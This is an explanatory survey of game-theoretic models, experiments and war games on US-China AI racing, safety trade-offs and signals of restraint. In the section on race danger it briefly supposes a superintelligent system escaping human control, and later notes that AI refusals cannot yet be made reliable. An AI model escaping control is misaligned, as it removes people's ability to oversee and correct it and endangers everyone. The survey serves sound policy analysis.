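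*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which states race even though they expect racing to harm them, because coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a strong objection to pauses if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But in an assurance game, an agreement can work without changing any payoffs if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

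Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, built a model that can produce either game, although their paper is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has only a chance *x* of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

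Suppose the first country gets 100, the second gets 20, and the slower one has a 30 per cent chance of being first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, a gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the harm from the danger is 10, both accelerate. If it is 20, they can hold back, but only if each is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too. In this model, the trust threshold is the gain divided by the harm, so a harm of 160 would lower it to 10 per cent.

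Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, which makes restraint easier to sustain, as long as cheating is visible and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. The threat is strongest when AGI seems far away. As AGI gets closer, a country has less to fear from future punishment, so an agreement could weaken when it is most needed.

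A model can account for the danger of advanced AI and still be a prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reduces every payoff by the chance of catastrophe but still assumes that each state would most like to advance alone. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both resort to sabotage.

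### How dangerous would the race have to be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the strongest case that the danger is large enough for a careful state to expect care from its rival. It starts from what supporters of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a rival about to lose the race would have reason to attack while it still could. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

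Katzke and Futerman assign illustrative payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. (The table in the paper fits the argument only if one reads the column player's number first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same. They infer that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make an agreement possible.

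In another, less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of a coup to the 10 per cent, and if these brought the total danger of building to 50 per cent, then 50 per cent trust would be enough. Their claim that imperfect verification is enough therefore depends on racing being very dangerous.

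The two governments may also differ on what they consider dangerous. Concentrated power at home plainly harms a democracy. A ruling party that already faces few checks may mind it less, although its leaders would have reason to fear whoever controlled the AI system.

Someone who doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage needs a different argument. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, has this doubt and points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far more powerful than its opponents. If the advantage is smaller, racing alone is less attractive, but a rival also has less reason to start a war over it.

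### When holding back alone makes sense

In the RAND model, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gains no safety, because both pay for the danger anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the danger depends on who wins. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused to take full precautions causes none. A state that pauses alone may therefore still win and spare everyone the risk. ("Pause" is a slightly misleading word here, since two states that both pause still produce a winner in the end.)

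For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the model gives three ranges. If a catastrophe is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is between 0.8 and 2.2 times as bad, they are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does. These boundaries depend heavily on the level of uncertainty, and halving it moves them to about 1.6 and 8.9.

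When one state is ahead, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe victory would be good, and that the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both go at the same pace. The leader should then pause even if the laggard races. The laggard should still race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent. Both states care equally about safety, and they would swap strategies if they swapped places. So if China cut corners while the United States was careful, an American could not conclude from this alone that China cares less about the danger, because China might only be behind.

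### How a leader might prove its restraint

A state close to a decisive strategic advantage needs its rivals to trust it, since a rival that expects to end up at its mercy may attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" another country, meaning use such an advantage to threaten that country's survival. Some American writing makes it harder to reassure rivals. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has called for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

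Kydd's remedy doesn't work well here. In the example with trust of 1 in 5, a hostile state will fake restraint unless the first round is worth at least 40 per cent of the second. If the prize in the second round is world dominance, no concession available today is nearly large enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a "type shift" problem, in which intentions change. A government in Beijing might believe the current American president but not the next one, or might doubt that anyone's good intentions would last once they held so much power.

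Most ordinary signals of restraint fail for these reasons. Spending money to look peaceful proves little, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding attack until its AI is ready. Breaking a public promise would damage America's reputation, but its voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. China would have the same difficulty if it were ahead, and it has no independent legislature or press to hold its leaders to a promise.

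Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that a state can recover only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But this would deter an attack only if the chips were worth more to the United States than domination, and a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force.

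A promise that the United States could not break would be more convincing. It might design its AI systems to refuse to help with a first strike, for instance, or its weapons to fire only in response to aggression. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. A system that did refuse could still invent something that others turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the safeguard. Rivals would also need very intrusive inspections to know that there were no secret systems. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, though they expect this to create openings for coercion as well as cooperation.

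Some measures need no new technology. Washington could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, or give Congress more say over first strikes. The wording of such laws would matter, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations expected to last more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner. New rules could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were close.

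Patell and Guest think that combining several weak measures might still help, because a rival doesn't have to be fully convinced. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. The overall risk is 10 per cent, and measures that halved the last figure would cut it to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war not worth starting. If Beijing also expected to catch up within a few years, the American promise of restraint would only have to hold until then.

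## Models of the race: how rivalry changes the safety a state chooses

Governments and companies usually choose a degree of caution when they decide how long to test a system, how many safeguards to add and how much computing power to devote to both. In models that treat safety this way, the same state, with the same values, can be very careful or very careless, depending on how far ahead it is and how badly it wants its rival not to win.

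### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

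A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and overtake. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. The follower prefers to overtake when

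*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ / *e*, or total safety if Δ / *e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

The follower doesn't win, so its safety level matters only as a threat to the leader. That level is just low enough that the follower would overtake the leader if the leader became any more careful.

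If enmity stays at 0.5 while the lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 80 per cent, although neither state's values have changed.

The enmity in this calculation is the follower's, so a leader that frightens its rival makes its own precautions riskier. If Beijing expected a victorious United States to leave China alone, it would have less reason to gamble on overtaking, and the United States could be more careful.

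### When a laggard gambles

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the state with the higher score always wins and that no state can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets states wait and learn. Each can deploy the most powerful technology it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Even the less advanced state has some chance of winning.

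A simplified case shows how enmity can lead a state that is behind in the race to gamble. Suppose the state will certainly lose if it waits, but has one chance to deploy the AI it has. Deploying has a 30 per cent chance of winning the race, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 59 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case the state still loses. A disaster counts as a harm of 1, and losing counts as a harm of *e*, the level of enmity. If enmity is 0.2, the expected harm is 0.2 from waiting and 0.11 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 0.23, from deploying, so the state waits. If enmity is 0.6, the expected harm is 0.6 from waiting and about 0.46 from deploying, so the state deploys.

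The laggard may become more cautious if it catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. In one example from the paper, the chance of disaster on each attempt falls from 11 to 1 per cent. A close race is then safer than one with a clear leader. But this is true only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of success. Otherwise the laggard holds off while it is behind, and the danger grows as it catches up.

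Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners far behind give up and those neck and neck run fairly, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. China might be in that position if it were three months behind and convinced that an American victory would be a catastrophe. Keeping it there could be more dangerous than letting it catch up or leaving it far behind. The paper warns against treating this as a reason to manage the gap and instead suggests reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in the model.

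A follower may also race when both sides are cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose shared risk grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern in which the leader slows down or pauses, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep pace with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

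Safety research can have opposite effects in the two models. In a low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both use only the weaker version once they are level. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research encourages restraint because it shortens the wait for a leader that pauses.

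Sheehan advises Americans to want their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes models much safer and slightly more capable. Stafford and colleagues complicate this advice by arguing that sharing such a technique is most likely to help when enmity is high. A bitter rival would deploy its most powerful system anyway, but a milder one might have held back if the technique had not made deployment look acceptable.

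### Knowing how strong the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase when states know each other's capabilities. The table applies their formulas to two states whose capabilities could fall anywhere within a given range. When the range is wide, capability matters more than cutting corners.

| What the states know | Risk with capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Risk with capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
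|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both | 42% | 67% |

If each state knows only its own capability, it cuts safety when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both states are weak. If both capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the two are close. Which case is more dangerous depends on the range of possible capabilities and the enmity between the states, but in this model the risk is always lowest when neither state knows any capability, including its own.

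*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a role for luck in who wins. It calls a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Under its formula, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and 95 per cent when it is 30. Armstrong and colleagues' result is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins.

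More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to help a state win. In one simulation, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters a lot, two states that learn they are equally capable gain little from cutting safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

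Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940 scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to finish first. The AI race may now be less decisive than the bomb race was in 1942, since America's nine-to-one advantage in computing power has produced only a short lead in released models. But the rapid spread of ideas between the two countries could explain the short lead just as well.

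The paper's historical examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. For instance, the paper classes the space race as high-risk because the rivals were close and their launches were public, but according to a footnote, that race probably carried less risk than many others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding a disaster, because they tend to try harder to limit casualties in war. If so, a democracy would choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The researchers assume this difference between regimes in their model. But the same logic applies to any state that believes its rival is careless, so American and Chinese officials could each cut safety and blame the other.

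Hidden progress causes a different problem when restraint depends on each side responding to the other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing an AI model internally and releasing it, during which a side that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. This is compatible with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, because openness can make a one-off contest fiercer and still be necessary for an agreement. The teams in their model make a single choice and cannot punish cheating.

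### Warnings that encourage a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI later expanded its own programme for giving security researchers access to its models, though Ding says one can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

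In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of the laboratories that find such a danger are at an advanced stage, and a competitor wants to speed up if it is at least 60 per cent sure that a warning came from one of them. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. With a moderate outside reward for reporting, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, and the warnings slightly reduce the overall risk of an accident. With a larger reward, the competitor speeds up after every warning, and the warnings slightly increase the risk. If laboratories offered the moderate reward can also report confidentially to defenders, the competitor speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings.

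If a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of accidents, it will publish one only when it expects the protection to outweigh the competitor's response. In that case, voluntary warnings always reduce risk. Governments rarely have such simple motives. Washington may also use a warning to argue for chip controls, and Beijing may use one to argue against American military AI, so warnings from either government may not always reduce risk.

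### Companies, countries and one-sided restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work.

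*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends this reasoning by arguing that if a catastrophe harms every state equally no matter who causes it, the size of that harm doesn't affect when each state decides to move. This is persuasive only if each state thinks its own choices barely affect the chance of a catastrophe, but when two countries lead, each can affect that chance a great deal.

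The results for firms don't transfer directly to countries. A government can merge companies or regulate all of them at once, but nobody can do that to the United States and China. The number of companies within each country may still affect safety, and a government that reduced competition at home might get more safety without its rival's help.

A firm that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a commitment can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far it goes. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader commits to a safety level before the follower responds. If the leader commits to 0.4, it wins, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If it commits to 0.5, the follower overtakes with safety just below 0.3, and the risk rises to about 70 per cent.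 If it commits to total safety, the follower overtakes with safety just below 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20 per cent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* likewise finds that if the follower keeps racing, a leading country's domestic limits can lower its own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for them all, the others slow only part of the way. In Gan's model, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts if they race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule.

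If all laboratories published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would also slow to the common pace. Chinese open-weight releases achieve only part of this, because a company can publish a finished model and keep the research behind it private, or release it after a delay.

### How much speed does safety cost?

All these models assume that safety measures reduce speed or performance. Rendall and colleagues write that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the size of the reduction in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

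He looked at American bills that would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. If a large company spent $25 million on testing and $25 billion on training a model, testing would add 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He allows perhaps another 1 per cent for future requirements such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

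Under Gan's formula, safety rules that took 2 per cent of the computing power used for research would lengthen an 18-month sprint by three or four days. Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind, so such rules would use up little of the lead. Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, or that many small burdens could add up. But he argues that selling advanced chips to China would matter far more, since one such proposal would have cut America's advantage to about twofold. He adds that some safety rules could help America, because tracking chips and protecting models from theft would make smuggling and espionage harder.

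His estimate covers what campaigners were asking for, which may be much less than a safe superintelligence would require. Gan calculates that halving the share of computing power used for research would delay the end of the sprint by about four months, which is longer than the lead Raschka measured. In the same model, making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety while still racing reduces the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to about 54 per cent, whereas moving at the common pace reduces it to about 4 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because the starting risk is assumed, but they show how someone could accept Alexander's arithmetic and still think that safety will require a large sacrifice, since extra time reduces the risk most.

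Armstrong and colleagues' result also depends on how much safety reduces a team's score. If total safety reduced it by *k* instead of 1, the leader's safety would be the smaller of 1 and Δ / (*k* × *e*). With *k* = 0.02, a lead of 0.02 would be enough for total safety even at maximum enmity. But if the two states were exactly level, both would still cut safety to nothing, however small *k* was, because the slightest cut would win. This effect would be weaker if luck also helped decide the winner, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

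### Whether a close race makes states readier to stop

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite lesson from a narrow lead. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning should run. If both start at the beginning, they should agree to cancel the race. Likewise, a risk-averse state should be less willing to race as its chance of losing grows.

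In a model of a race with momentum, each step ahead is worth more than the last. The leader then has the most reason to keep investing, while states that are level gain little from their first investments because the rival can match them. This depends on each side seeing what the other invests. A state that expected to pull ahead unnoticed would have good reason to start early.

The two arguments are compatible because states cannot cancel the race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If enmity is 0.5 and the states could agree to take full precautions instead of racing, with each equally likely to be first, each would have an average payoff of 0.75. The table shows their payoffs without an agreement.

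| Lead | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

When the states are level, both would gain a lot from the agreement. With a lead of 0.4 or more, the leader would refuse it. Racing is dangerous when the lead is narrow, which makes the states more willing to stop.

Whether the two governments would stop depends on more than the payoffs. Goldstein and Salib assume that leaders fear losing enough to prefer the status quo, but people who are behind may take more risks, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates. Each government would also need to trust the other to keep the agreement.

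Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory in which both countries would share control and profits. They think each country would need to see only the other's most advanced work, which requires large and conspicuous facilities. Seeing that work would help against a big secret project. But if two evenly matched states had both promised total safety, either could win by secretly cutting its own safety very slightly, which would raise its average payoff from 0.75 to nearly 1.

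## Laboratory experiments and war games

Game theorists usually assume that each side works out its best move and expects its rival to do the same. In experiments where people played similar games, careful players often failed to cooperate even though cooperating would have left them better off, and players took more risks after a rival had taken one.

### When careful players distrust each other

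Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and made each player benign or hostile by setting what they could earn. A benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, and a hostile player earned the reverse. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair played two rounds, with the first worth from one-fifth as much as the second to twice as much.

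The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the first round's cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85 per cent. Partners' trust rose more after cooperation in a first round with higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had moderate stakes.

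But players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the actual rate of cooperation peaked at just over 40 per cent. The rate reached 54 per cent when players knew that their partner had a two in three chance of being benign. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with moderate stakes.

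Some of this caution was sensible, because a player who expects others to be uncooperative has less reason to take a risk. Yoder and Haynes allowed for that by calculating the best move from how participants actually behaved. When cooperating was the better choice, benign players still refused to cooperate in the first round 43 per cent of the time. In one such case, cooperation earned 91 cents on average and refusal earned 65 cents. The players who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

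Two careful governments could therefore fail to cooperate even after one had made a sincere concession that required sacrifice. If Beijing or Washington rejected the other's offer of restraint, that would be weak evidence of hostility. Accepting a concession at face value would also be a mistake, since about 15 per cent of the cooperative moves that required the most sacrifice came from hostile players. Governments face a harder problem than the students did, because nobody tells them the true odds that their rival is benign.

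### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a laboratory version of the AI race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each running a company competing for "technological supremacy". Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

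The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who always chose it.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of that group were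 South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. The table gives the average number of points a player would earn over nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | One Unsafe move | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
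| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe move adds only a 10 per cent risk and turns a tie into a win. But most participants chose Unsafe much more often than that. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had just done so. This may not be simple cause and effect, because both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in their race.

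The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. After a round in which the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated odds were slightly higher for each step ahead.

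Players who were far behind also had a financial reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect the higher payment for Unsafe moves at no risk. A country that fell behind in AI could still be harmed if its own system escaped control.

The experiment differs most from a real AI race in who bears the risk. A setback in the experiment cost the winner their earnings and did not affect the other player, whereas losing control of a very powerful AI could harm both countries. It is hard to tell whether sharing the risk would make people more careful, because more people would suffer, or less careful, because a rival could cause the same disaster anyway.

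Still, the experiment suggests that we shouldn't judge a rival's character from its conduct in a race. Participants who liked risky gambles were no more likely than others to choose Unsafe, and their rival's previous move predicted their choices better. Participants could also see every move their rival made. Governments often can't, and one that assumes the worst may take risks because it wrongly believes its rival is taking them.

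### Decisions made in groups

Leaders rarely decide alone, so it matters whether advisers would catch their mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments on this question. They covered three habits of thought that favour confrontation: dismissing a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that an adversary meant to cause harm, and taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than similar-minded ones.

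All three could affect relations over AI. The habit of dismissing an adversary's proposals may have contributed to Beijing's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, although his support for chip restrictions gave Beijing a real reason to object. A government that sees intent behind every harm would be more likely to mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, which is what worries Xiao. If leaders gamble to avoid losses, the country that is behind may take risks it would refuse if it were ahead.

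Carly Wayne, one of Kertzer's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that their work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making" (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). The finding applies equally to a president's advisers in Washington and the Communist Party's leadership in Beijing.

Groups may also be slower to learn about an adversary. In another large experiment, reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less after receiving new information. The experiment didn't directly test how groups respond to signs of restraint. But if they are equally slow to change their minds about a rival's caution, a concession that persuades one analyst may not persuade the committee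 the analyst advises.

Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, also show that a group's voting rule can increase or reduce bluffing, depending on what each side stands to gain. Their experiment varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules. Participants did not behave as the standard theory of individual players predicts, but a version designed for teams was broadly right. A committee is therefore not always more cautious or more aggressive than a single leader.

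The choice of advisers also seems to matter in real decisions. Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. Comparable Chinese records are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat the study there.

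### Students, volunteers and officials

There is some evidence against dismissing these experiments just because the players are students playing for a dollar rather than presidents. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair showing how political elites and the public responded to the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in foreign policy opinions came from differences in characteristics such as background, rather than from the elites' expertise.

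Members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, also took part in an experiment on costly signals. The signals changed their estimates of another country's resolve, as theory predicts, but some legislators found them much more convincing than others did. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. Yoder and Haynes likewise found worst-case thinking in only some of their students. A country's response to a rival's restraint may therefore depend on who is in office.

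Yoder and Haynes point out that officials may reason more carefully than students, so governments might cooperate more than the participants did. Officials can also study a rival for years. But they may have to act quickly, and Kertzer and colleagues found that people making snap judgements tend to favour retaliation and shows of resolve, while those who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. Their evidence included an experiment under time pressure and the language American officials used during the Cold War.

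The more serious limitation is that an experimenter decides what the players want. Because Yoder and Haynes decided which players were benign, they could measure how often benign players failed to trust each other. Such a game cannot show whether the Chinese or the American government is benign, or which of them takes more care with AI. The volunteers in the race experiment played as companies, and the largest national group was South African, so their choices are not evidence of a Chinese or American national character.

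### War games about AI

Players in war games have more freedom than players in laboratory games, and they usually know more about the subject. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and one or more technology companies from those countries. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policies and decides how to spend its research capacity, and can do either in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

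Near the end of almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay it for safety, but no team ever did. Many players already knew about the dangers, and the companies they played had often spent earlier turns telling governments to take safety seriously. In some games, though, players paused development before AI reached that level, and those games tended to go better.

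Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated. Hurried agreements near the end of a game were especially likely to fail. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, which is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's argument about a decisive advantage. Teams also stole one another's research in nearly every game, which could quickly erase a lead.

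Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and often as more predictable. They portrayed the companies as less careful than either government. This is surprising because the players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, who might have been expected to assume the opposite. Their play shows how they imagined China, but it is not evidence of how China behaves. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

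The rules also made it easier for China to stay steady. The American team faced an election every two turns and, if it tried to nationalise a company, had to pass extra tests representing opposition from Congress or the courts. The Chinese team could take over its companies more easily. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the game can't provide independent evidence for them because they were built into its rules.

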